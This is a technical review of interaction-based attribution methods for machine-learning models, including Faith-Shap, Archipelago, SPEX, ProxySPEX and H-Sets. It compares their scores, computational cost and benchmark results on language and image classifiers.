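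The axioms also rule out some results we would want. Sikdar and colleagues require that a group's score be at least the sum of the scores of two separate parts, arguing that features which collaborate can't lose value. In an OR, the second feature adds nothing once the first is present, but a score that obeys this rule can't show that overlap. The method needs only the gradients along one path, and it is better suited to measuring how important a phrase is than to finding interactions. In "Frenetic but not really funny", which the model rated negative, the phrase "Frenetic but" scored 0.407 and "not really funny" scored 0.454.

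### Archipelago: find the groups, then score them

Archipelago, which Michael Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses one calculation to find the groups and another to score them. To detect interactions, it computes the second difference of every pair twice, once with all the other features at their baseline values and once with them at their actual values. It squares the two results before averaging them, so that results with opposite signs don't cancel. It then takes the strongest pairs and merges those that share a feature into larger groups.

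The score of a group is simply the output when only that group is present, minus the output at the baseline:

score(S) = f(S) − f(∅)

In the three-feature example, Archipelago detects one interacting pair, x1 and x2, and assigns a score of 4 to the pair and 1 to x3. For the majority vote, each pair's two second differences are +1 and −1, so the average of their squares is 1, and Archipelago detects the interaction that Faith-Shap scored as zero. It then merges all three features into one group with a score of 1.

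This score includes the features' individual effects as well as their interaction. For x1 + x2 + 4·x1·x2, the pair scores 6, although its dividend is 4. The score is easier to explain to a user than the dividend because it is the result of a simple experiment. However, merging overlapping pairs can lose detail. For x1·x2 + x2·x3, Archipelago merges the two pairs into one group with a score of 2, so the user can't see that x1 and x3 don't interact.

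### Splitting a joint effect between its members

Users sometimes want a score for each feature, for instance to tell a loan applicant which of two changes mattered more. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, keep each group's Harsanyi dividend but question the Shapley value's equal split of it among the group's features. They divide each feature's move from baseline to input into small steps, treat every step as a player, and give each feature the total Shapley value of its steps. One step per feature gives the equal split, and the result approaches Integrated Gradients as the number of steps grows.

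For x1²·x2 with a baseline of zero, the dividend of 1 splits into 1/2 and 1/2 with one step per feature. The split approaches 2/3 and 1/3 as the number of steps increases. For 4·x1·x2, the split is equal for any number of steps. On a German credit dataset, Belahcen and Mussard report that the finer split changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases.

One argument is that a feature deserves more credit if it has to move first for an interaction to start. This only makes sense if the feature can move gradually. If a category has no valid intermediate value, the outputs at its two end values can be mixed in proportion instead. If every feature in the group needs this treatment, the joint effect grows as a simple product and the features again share the credit equally.

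### How much computation do the indices need?

Like exact Shapley values, the exact indices generally require the model's output on every mask, so researchers estimate them from samples for larger inputs. Tsai and colleagues counted the model runs needed to get the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001.

| Index | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank marketing, 17 features |
|---|---|---|
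| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Faith-Shap's advantage comes partly from how it was estimated. It was fitted by regression with a penalty that favours small scores, while the other two indices were estimated by sampling random orders of the features. Each index was compared with its own exact values, so the table measures how accurately each was estimated and doesn't show which scores are more useful.

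*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, January 2026) speeds up the exact calculation of Faith-Shap with a tensor train, which represents a huge table as a chain of small ones. A group's Faith-Shap score is its dividend plus a correction from the dividends of larger groups. The weight of each larger group in the correction depends only on its size and the size of the group being scored, so the algorithm can go through the features one at a time and keep just two running counts, one for each size.

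With 14 features and an order of 3, the new method's reported running time is 25 milliseconds, compared with 2 seconds for the exact mode of an existing program called SHAP-IQ and 6.9 seconds for a direct calculation. Memory use fell from 4.1 gigabytes to 21 megabytes. With 20 features, the new method took 8 seconds, while SHAP-IQ ran out of memory.

Some of this gain comes from a weakness in the competing program, SHAP-IQ. Kim and Lee found that it stores a whole table with 2^n rows and 2^n columns, although only the diagonal matters. They also list a puzzling time of more than an hour for the direct calculation with 16 features. By their highest estimate of its growth, going from 14 to 16 features should multiply the time by about 16, to roughly two minutes.

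The reported time depends only on the number of features and the order, so it apparently leaves out running the model. In their set-up, each mask needs 100 runs to average over replacement values, so 20 features need about 105 million runs, which will often take much longer than computing the indices. They put the practical limit at about 25 features, far below the number of words in an ordinary document.

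Integrated Hessians avoids listing the masks, but it still produces a score for every pair. In tests by Janizek and colleagues, it was slower than existing methods when there were few features and faster than most when there were many. They estimated that sampling the Shapley interaction index for 1,000 inputs with 500 features would take 1,000 hours.

### Is the choice of index arbitrary?

Scores for the same group differ mostly because they measure different things, though a sceptic could say that having so many lets an analyst pick whichever one supports the conclusion they want.

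| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| What does this group add to the baseline beyond what its smaller groups add? | Harsanyi dividend |
| How much does one feature's Shapley value change when another is always present instead of always absent? | Shapley interaction index |
| What do small groups add at the baseline, with all larger interactions shared among groups of one size? | Shapley-Taylor index |
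| Which short list of scores best predicts the outputs on masks? | Faith-Shap |
| How much of one feature's Integrated Gradients score is due to another feature? | Integrated Hessians |
| What does this group do when everything else is at the baseline? | Archipelago |
| How important is this phrase compared with others in the sentence? | Integrated Directional Gradients |

Faith-Shap is the natural choice among the three indices for predicting what the model does when we remove features, provided its weights suit the masks we care about. Kim and Lee call it the principled choice whenever faithfulness matters, but they assume that faithfulness means this kind of prediction. A user who asks what a pair adds to an empty input should use the dividend, even if a short list of dividends predicts the other masks poorly.

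After choosing the question, the analyst still has to choose the baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution assumes something about what a missing feature means, and the same is true of group scores. In the three-feature example, moving the baseline to (1,0,0) shifts the pair's whole dividend to x2, just as it changed the Shapley values. How we fill in missing features also matters. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that the Shapley-Taylor index satisfies an axiom about unused features when the replacement values are chosen without regard to the remaining features, but not when they depend on them.

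The analyst also chooses the order, which can change the scores of single features too. In the eleven-person example, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.5 at order 1 and 0.95 at order 2. The analyst can check an order by computing both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. If they disagree, the model has interactions larger than the order allows. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because the effects of several larger interactions can cancel.

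Finally, the analyst decides what counts as one feature. If we treat x1 and x2 as a single unit that is either present or absent, the unit gets a Shapley value of 4 and no interactions are left to report. Likewise, when we combine pixels into patches or word pieces into words, the interactions inside each unit become part of its score.

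## Can interactions be found in the long inputs of language models?

A film review of 400 words contains 79,800 pairs of words and over 10 million triples. The number of groups of up to d features, out of n, grows on the order of nᵈ. There are about 79 million groups of up to five among 100 features, and over 8 trillion among 1,000. Faith-Shap and the other indices score every group up to the chosen size, so they are infeasible to compute for long documents. The methods that work on long texts assume that only a few groups matter and search for those without listing the rest.

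### The Fourier form

These methods use a different list of numbers from the Harsanyi dividends. Let sᵢ be −1 if the mask keeps feature i and +1 if it doesn't. We can write any function on masks as a sum with one term for each group T:

f(S) = Σ F(T) × (product of sᵢ over the features in T)

The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the average, over all 2ⁿ masks, of the output times that product. For the three-feature example the result is

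f = 1.5 − s1 − s2 + s1·s2 − 0.5·s3

The Fourier form has five terms, whereas the same function has only two nonzero dividends. But the Fourier form is less sensitive to noise, because each coefficient is an average and errors don't accumulate as they do in the dividends of large groups.

The Fourier form also makes it easy to measure how well a surrogate predicts the model. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the surrogate) / (variance of the output), over all masks

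R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the average output, and negative for a surrogate that does worse than that. In practice, researchers estimate R² from random masks. The variance of the output equals the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. In the example, this is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 3.25. The best additive surrogate keeps only the single-feature terms, which account for 2.25 of the variance, so its R² is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. Adding the pair's term raises R² to 1.

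Using the Shapley values as a surrogate, with the baseline output of 0 as the constant, gives an R² of only 0.38. The best additive surrogate is −1 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3, which has the same three scores but a different constant. It predicts −1 at the baseline and 4 at the full input, where the true outputs are 0 and 5. The Shapley surrogate is exact on those two masks but does worse on the rest.

### SPEX: finding the large coefficients

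*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique from digital communications to find the large Fourier coefficients. It sets up eight switches, each of which flips a random half of the features between kept and masked, and runs the model at all 256 settings. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of a different collection of groups. If few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one of them.

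SPEX then works out which group a large total comes from. It runs the same 256 masks again with an extra set of features flipped. A group's coefficient changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of its members, so flipping x1 alone shows whether the group includes x1. With 1,000 features, flipping them one at a time would take 1,000 repeats. SPEX chooses the flipped sets from an error-correcting code, which reduces this to about 55. The pattern of sign changes then identifies any group of up to five features, and smaller groups can be identified even if a few signs are wrong.

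SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from every total that includes it. This may leave another total with just one large coefficient, so the search repeats until it finds nothing new. SPEX uses three independent sets of switches because two groups that share a total in one set will probably fall in different totals in another.

At this setting, SPEX needs 21,504 model runs for an input of 12 to 36 features and 43,008 for an input of about 1,000 to 2,000. The number of runs grows much more slowly than the input, but it is still a lot of computation to explain one output of a large model.

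### ProxySPEX: letting decision trees do the search

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs about tenfold for the same R². (This is Landon Butler, not the Butler of *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*.) The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks, each of which keeps every feature with a probability of one half.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to the results. These are a series of decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones leave.
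3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Refit those coefficients to the same masks by regression, if cross-validation shows that this helps.

The third step needs no further model runs, because a tree's coefficients can be calculated from its branches. Take a tree for 4·x1·x2 that splits first on x1 and then, if x1 is present, on x2. The second split gives 0 if x2 is absent and 4 if it is present. Half the sum of these outputs, 2, is the constant for that branch, and half their difference, −2, is the coefficient of x2. The branch without x1 always outputs 0. Combining the two branches in the same way gives 1 for the constant, −1 for x1, −1 for x2 and 1 for the pair, as in the formula above. To combine several trees, one adds their coefficients.

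Trees grow one split at a time, so they find an interaction most easily when some of its features also matter on their own. In exclusive-or, the average output is a half whether x1 is present or not, so splitting on x1 first does not improve the tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when trees did badly on a synthetic function that had terms for ten random groups of five features but none for subsets of those groups.

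### Do large interactions come with their subsets?

ProxySPEX therefore depends on language models having few interactions like exclusive-or. To check, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX, which makes no such assumption, on film reviews and captioned photographs until R² passed 0.9. They took the groups with the largest coefficients and dropped one member at a time. On average, the smaller group was also among those with the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time. They call such interactions hierarchical.

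Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier form itself. The product 4·x1·x2 is zero unless both features are present, but its single-feature coefficients are as large as the pair's. A model that responded only to complete phrases would therefore look perfectly hierarchical by this measure. The finding is a good reason to use trees, but it doesn't show that the words in an important phrase also affect the output on their own.

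### How much do interactions improve the prediction?

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets. The last column gives the number of runs per input at their largest budget, 8·n·log₂(n).

| Dataset | Inputs tested | Features per input | Model | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 20 film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT | 16,400–36,900 |
| HotpotQA | 50 questions on several Wikipedia articles | 64–128 sentences | Llama | 3,100–7,200 |
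| DROP | 50 questions that require counting or sorting facts in a text | 256–512 words | Llama | 16,400–36,900 |
| MS-COCO | 50 photographs with captions | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP | 2,800–4,400 |

For the two question-answering tasks, the output being explained is the perplexity of the model's original answer, a measure of how unlikely the model is to give that answer when part of the input is missing. The paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters for these tasks, but the appendix lists one with 3 billion.

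The additive baseline is LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many scores to zero. On average, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's. As the number of masks grew, LASSO's R² levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept improving, which suggests that LASSO had reached the limit of what scores for single features can predict. For the reviews and photographs, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the R² of the full list.

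Kang and colleagues give more detailed figures for SPEX, measured on 10,000 random masks per input. For the additive fit, the table shows the better result of LIME and the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value is the best additive fit when all masks count equally. The fourth column shows the result for the best index that scores every group up to some size.

| Input | SPEX | Additive fit | Index that lists all groups | SHAP |
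|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | not feasible | −6.77 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | not feasible | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
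| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible | −0.31 |

The SHAP column makes interactions look far more important than they are, because Shapley values aren't fitted to predict the model's output under random masks. The three-feature example shows how much R² they can lose through the constant alone. The additive fit is the fair comparison, and the gain over it ranges from 0.04 to 0.29.

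For reviews of 128 words or more, SPEX kept fewer coefficients than the review had words, so its gain doesn't come from using more coefficients. But on DROP and HotpotQA, SPEX leaves between a third and a half of the variance unexplained, so its coefficients are far from a complete description of the model.

### What a high R² can miss

If a random mask removes each word of a 400-word review with probability one half, the number of words kept is nearly always between 160 and 240. The researchers train and test their surrogates on such masks, so R² measures how well the surrogate predicts the model's response to texts with about half their words removed. These texts are an extreme case of distribution shift, whereas the user asked about the full text.

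As with the overlapping products, a large interaction may have little effect on an average over random masks. Suppose ten words each add 0.1 to the output, and another ten form a quotation that adds 1 only if all ten are present. A surrogate that ignores the quotation still has an R² of 0.96, but it predicts an output of 1 for the full text instead of 2.

Masks that keep most of the text would test this. A careful report would give R² separately for masks that keep half the words and masks that keep, say, 95%.

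### Removing features from the full input

Butler and colleagues' removal test starts from the full input. For each number r, they use the surrogate to choose the r features whose joint removal should change the output most, then remove them and measure the change. They therefore don't have to turn a group explanation into a ranking. In the three-feature example with r set to 2, a surrogate that includes the pair would choose x1 and x3. An additive surrogate with scores of 2, 2 and 1 would choose x1 and x2, whose removal lowers the output less.

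Choosing the best set is a hard search problem in general, but a surrogate with few terms turns it into a small integer program that takes negligible time to solve. ProxySPEX found sets that changed the output over 20% more than LASSO's sets did. Given the same number of masks, SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews. The result is better evidence than R² alone that the interactions matter near the full text, at least when r is small, because a large r again produces text unlike anything people write.

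Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions SPEX found with human labels. In HotpotQA, the sentences needed to answer each question are labelled, and SPEX recovered more of them than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf did. In one 128-sentence example, its top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, though a model that answers correctly probably does use those sentences.

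Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. Asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, the model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model was following the familiar version of the puzzle.

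A small Llama model made the same mistake, and SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence of the prompt, a warning that pulling the lever may cause strain because you haven't stretched. That sentence should make the right answer easier, but removing it raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, which is consistent with the negative scores. This is only one prompt, and those scores were mostly for single words, but testing the explanation this way is still more convincing than asking whether it looks sensible.

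### Attention heads as features

The same method works on parts of the model instead of parts of the input. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B as features. Attention heads move information between tokens, and this model has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers. Working with the 96 heads in three layers at a time, they set the outputs of random subsets to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. Testing the 5,000 subsets took about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

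They then used the surrogate to decide which heads to keep and tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions. In early, middle and late layers, the heads ProxySPEX chose gave higher accuracy than those LASSO chose or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, made up a larger share of the squared coefficients in the later layers. With 111 test questions, one answer changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

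### Shapley and Banzhaf interactions from trees

ProxySPEX calculates the interactions of the trees, which will differ from those of the language model wherever the trees fit badly. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, add a correction. These indices are linear, so

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the errors of the trees

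Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the first part exactly. Each leaf of a tree applies only to masks that keep certain features and leave out certain others, and a known formula gives the interactions of a function this simple. Adding up the results for all the leaves avoids the Fourier step, whose running time can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. ProxySHAP estimates the second part from the masks it has already run.

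The correction can make the scores worse, because the variance of the estimate can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the group. With 100 features and 10,000 masks, that ratio is 0.01 for pairs and 1 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masks is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For a long document, that usually means leaving out the correction and accepting the bias of the trees.

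Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and a leading regression method, often by orders of magnitude. But Thies and colleagues measured these errors against exact index values, and they ran every mask only for inputs of up to 25 features. The larger inputs with exact values were tables, graphs and synthetic functions. They acknowledge that many of the models for tables were boosted trees, which favours a tree-based method. An accurately computed index can still predict poorly, as the Shapley interaction index did for the three-way product.

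They tested prediction separately on CLIP, using 200 photographs with captions and 60 to 72 features per pair. ProxySHAP without the correction did better than both ProxySPEX and the original regression method, as measured by the area between the insertion and deletion curves. With the correction, it took about ten times as long and did no better.

All the language-model R² values above come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. Baniecki and colleagues also looked at pairs of tokens in Gemma 3, but describe that analysis as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts. There is no strong reason to expect the same sparsity in a much larger model, or in one that reasons at length before answering.

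### Words, sentences or chosen phrases

Grouping features into larger units makes the R² test easier to pass, because the test no longer detects interactions within a unit. In the three-feature example, an additive surrogate reaches an R² of 1 when x1 and x2 are treated as one unit. R² values for words and for sentences therefore aren't comparable, even for the same text.

Scoring larger units takes much less computation but loses detail. By the largest budget above, a 400-word review needs about 27,700 runs when scored word by word and about 700 when scored as 20 sentences. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, which don't show that the words work as a double negative. A single score for the whole sentence doesn't show this either.

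Users can also choose the groups themselves. In *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), they select phrases and get a Shapley value for each. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini advises a customer who dislikes raw meat to avoid a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for sentences had a fidelity of 0.77, based on deletion and insertion curves. Fidelity rose to 0.96 after the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish". The curves count the share of words removed, not the share of groups, so large groups don't get an automatic advantage.

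In their user study, ten people made explanations with the tool. Four machine-learning experts then each made ten comparisons of these explanations with those from two automatic methods. Averaged over five kinds of task, they chose the human-made explanation as most helpful 64% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, and 40 judgements from four people are too few to give a precise figure.

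The experts judged helpfulness, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. People naturally divide a text where they expect the reasons to be, and a user who keeps adjusting the groups until the fidelity score looks good will tend to overestimate fidelity. A fairer test would fix the groups first and then measure fidelity on new masks.

### When the model answers differently each time

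So far, we have assumed that each mask gives one output. But a language model usually samples its words at random, so the same masked prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies how this randomness affects the Shapley value's guarantees.

Completeness is the first property to fail when the model's output for the same input varies between runs. With two features, we add half the output for x1 alone to the score of x1 and subtract half of it from the score of x2. These terms cancel if both scores use the same run. If each score uses a separate run, and the model gives 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second, the scores add up to 0.1 more than they should.

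The remedy is to run each mask once and store the result, which restores completeness and saves runs. But the scores then describe one particular set of random draws, and a second set would give different scores that also satisfy completeness. Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. Storing the average of several answers for each mask reduces the problem.

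Storing results doesn't fully protect the axiom about unused features either. Naudot and colleagues count it as satisfied because a feature scores zero if adding it never changes the recorded outputs. But the model's answers to the prompts with and without that feature are sampled separately, so even a word that the model ignores completely will usually get a nonzero score.

They compared the variants using GPT-4.1 mini, with prompts that listed 4 to 10 symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. The stored version stayed closest to the version that reran every mask, while leave-one-out scores varied more. The version they used as the standard was random, so the test can't show which scores are closest to the model's average behaviour.

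Sampling makes interactions harder to measure than single effects. CafGa queries the model ten times per mask and records the share of answers that meet a condition. If the true share is one half, the standard error of the recorded share is about 0.16. A second difference combines four such shares, so its standard error is about 0.32. Only a very large interaction would be detectable with a single set of four masks.

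SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid this noise on the question-answering tasks by measuring the perplexity of one fixed answer, which needs no sampling. The explanation then applies only to that exact wording, so a masked prompt that leads to a correct paraphrase can still count as a large change. This matters little for the short answers in these tests. For a reasoning model, the probability of the final answer also depends on the sampled reasoning before it, so each mask would require averaging over many chains of reasoning. Naudot and colleagues point out that each chain already takes a lot of computation to generate.

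## Are group explanations of image classifiers more faithful?

A single pixel carries little information about what a photograph shows, so images seem a natural case for scoring features in groups. One way to do this is to search for groups of pixels that together affect the output of a trained classifier. The other is to build a classifier whose output is a sum of group scores, which then serve as its explanation.

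### Growing groups from the Hessian

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use the input Hessian to find groups in a finished network. The logits of a ReLU network have no curvature at almost any input, so they first smooth the slope of each ReLU. The method then has six steps:

1. Divide the image into segments with Segment Anything, a network that outlines objects and their parts.
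2. Compute Integrated Gradients and take the highest-scoring feature that lies in a segment. This is the seed.
3. Compute the seed's row of the Hessian, which shows how much each other feature changes the seed's slope. Add the features whose entries exceed 0.5.
4. Treat the added features as new seeds and repeat until the set has 2,000 features (3,000 for one of the two datasets).
5. Discard the segment that contained the first seed and start again, until there are five sets.
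6. Score each set.

According to the paper's text, sets preferably grow within one segment, but in its printed algorithm the segments affect only the choice of the first seed.

Mehrotra and colleagues score a set by adapting Integrated Directional Gradients, which Sikdar and colleagues designed for phrases. They draw random subsets of the set and compute each subset's average slope as in the original method, but take absolute values before averaging instead of after. The set's score is the sum of these averages.

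In the three-feature example, suppose x1 is the seed. The Hessian entry for x1 and x2 is 4, so x2 joins the set and x3 doesn't. The average slopes are 2 for x1, 2 for x2 and about 2.8 for both together. If each subset counts once, these add up to a score of 6.8 for the set, although the whole output is 5. As with Integrated Directional Gradients, the interaction affects only which features are grouped, and the score doesn't measure it.

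### H-Sets against its rivals

Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on four networks, using ImageNet and CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They used ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, and measured how far performance dropped as they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, where a larger drop is better.

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) presents MoXI, one of the rival methods. MoXI starts with a blank image and repeatedly adds the patch that raises the classifier's confidence most. The last column of the table gives the Gini index of the H-Sets maps.

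| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Archipelago | CAFO and CASO | MoXI | H-Sets | Gini index, H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
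| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

In the main comparison, which leaves out DeepLIFT, H-Sets has the highest mean score in all eight rows. Its lead over the runner-up is between 0.01 and 0.05, and in three rows it is no larger than the runner-up's standard deviation over five runs.

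Integrated Gradients, which scores features individually, comes second on three of the four CUB networks. DeepLIFT, another single-feature method, beats H-Sets on two ImageNet networks, though its results appear only in the appendix. Archipelago, which scores groups, is far behind on several networks. These results don't show that group methods in general are more faithful than single-feature ones.

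The comparison may also be unfair to MoXI. Sumiyasu and colleagues published two versions, one that adds patches to a blank image and one that removes them from the full image. Mehrotra and colleagues used the version that adds patches, although ROAD removes pixels. They also don't report a score for a random map, so we can't tell how much of each score would come from removing pixels at random.

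A second test gives weaker support. It removes random sets of features and correlates their average attribution with the change in the logit. In Mehrotra and colleagues' table, Archipelago scores higher than H-Sets on DenseNet with both datasets, and CAFO does so on CUB (0.144 against 0.029), although they write that H-Sets "consistently outperforms all other methods" on this test. Most of the correlations are close to zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 or more.

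### Why CAFO and CASO tie

CASO and CAFO have the same ROAD score to two decimals in all eight rows. Both are below Integrated Gradients in seven of them.

The choice of images probably explains much of the tie. Mehrotra and colleagues used 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly, and a network is usually more confident when it is right. The rank-one theorem of Singla and colleagues implies that the CAFO and CASO maps nearly coincide at high confidence. Singla and colleagues expected curvature to help at low confidence, which this experiment hardly tests. The maps still differed in some cases, such as on CUB with VGG, where the average Gini index was 0.64 for CAFO and 0.49 for CASO.

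### The sparsity follows from the settings

H-Sets has the highest average Gini index in five of the eight rows of the main comparison, and ties with Archipelago in a sixth. But the limits on the number and size of the sets largely determine this result. Five sets of 2,000 features cover at most 10,000 of the 150,528 input values in an ImageNet image, or 6.6%. If those features all had the same score and the rest had zero, the Gini index would be 1 − 0.066, or about 0.93, and unequal scores could only raise it.

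The same calculation nearly reproduces the results for other set sizes on MobileNet:

| Largest set size | Gini index if scores in the sets are equal | Reported Gini index | ROAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

As with CAFO, the analyst chooses how sparse the map is. The ROAD scores vary little across set sizes, and the smallest sets do slightly better than the default of 2,000.

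### Which step produces the gain?

H-Sets combines Integrated Gradients, a segmentation network and the Hessian. Mehrotra and colleagues tested it without segmentation and, separately, with random seeds. The table shows the ROAD scores.

| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients alone | Full H-Sets | No segmentation | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
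| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Random seeds lower the score in every row, by up to 0.15. Removing segmentation clearly lowers it in four rows (ImageNet with ResNet and three CUB networks) and makes little difference in the others. In those four, H-Sets without segmentation scores below plain Integrated Gradients, so the Hessian and the seeds alone aren't enough to beat it.

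The experiments don't include a control that replaces the Hessian step. A suitable control would keep the seeds, segments and set sizes but fill each set with the pixels nearest the seed, or with the pixels in the segment that have the highest Integrated Gradients scores. If the control did as well, the gain would come from grouping neighbouring pixels around a good starting point.

The closest evidence is an experiment that varies the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8. On MobileNet with ImageNet, the ROAD score stays between 0.37 and 0.41 with no clear trend. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the exact Hessian values don't matter much. The Gini index stays at 0.95 or 0.96, which suggests that the sets reach about the same size at every threshold.

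The threshold has no natural scale either, because the size of the Hessian entries depends on how the researcher smooths the ReLUs. With the smoothing constant that Mehrotra and colleagues use in their plots, the second derivative of a single unit is about 32 at its kink. A constant 100 times larger would reduce this to about 3.

The H-Sets paper also tests whether segmentation hides a model's reliance on something other than the object. When a digit classifier was trained on images with a small decoy patch that reveals the label, H-Sets highlighted the patch. The paper credits the Hessian for this result, but Integrated Gradients chooses the seeds and could have found the patch without the Hessian.

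### A score without a sign

Mehrotra and colleagues claim that their set scores satisfy nine axioms, but three of these can't all hold. Non-negativity requires every score to be at least zero. Linearity means that reversing the sign of the model's output reverses the sign of every score. Scores can meet both requirements only if they are zero for every model, which the sensitivity axiom rules out.

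The conflict comes from the absolute value in the definition of the score, which their proof of linearity and printed algorithm both leave out. Without the absolute value, linearity holds for a given set, but scores can be negative.

Approximate completeness, another of the nine, requires the set scores to add up to at most the image's logit minus the baseline's logit. This fails in the three-feature example if each subset counts once, because the scores add up to 6.8 and the logit difference is 5. It also fails whenever the image has a lower logit than the baseline, because positive scores can't add up to a negative number.

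A user therefore can't tell whether a highlighted region supports the class or counts against it. Archipelago's group scores, however, can be positive or negative. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) illustrates why this matters with the words "bad" and "awful" in a film review. Archipelago gives the pair a negative score because together the words lower the rating. Their interaction is positive, because the second word lowers the rating less when the first is already there. The H-Sets score would be positive whether the words raised or lowered the rating.

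The Hessian step loses signs in a different way, by keeping only entries above a positive threshold. It therefore ignores pairs in which one feature weakens the effect of the other. Suppose a photograph contains two flowers and either alone is enough for the classifier. This is the OR function from earlier, whose mixed second derivative is −1, so the step would not add either flower to the other's set. Archipelago would detect this pair because it squares its second differences.

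### Testing the effect of interactions directly

Sumiyasu and colleagues ran the kind of control that H-Sets lacks. They arranged four handwritten digits in a square and trained a network to add them up, counting repeats once. For 8, 8, 5 and 4, the answer is 17. A method that ranks the digits by their separate effects would choose both 8s first, although the second adds nothing. MoXI accounts for the digits already chosen, so it should pick 8, then 5, then 4.

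One experiment compared MoXI with a version that ignores interactions. With two or three of the four digits visible, the network was more accurate when MoXI had chosen them than when the other version had. Because the two versions differ only in their use of interactions, this is good evidence that using interactions helps on this task.

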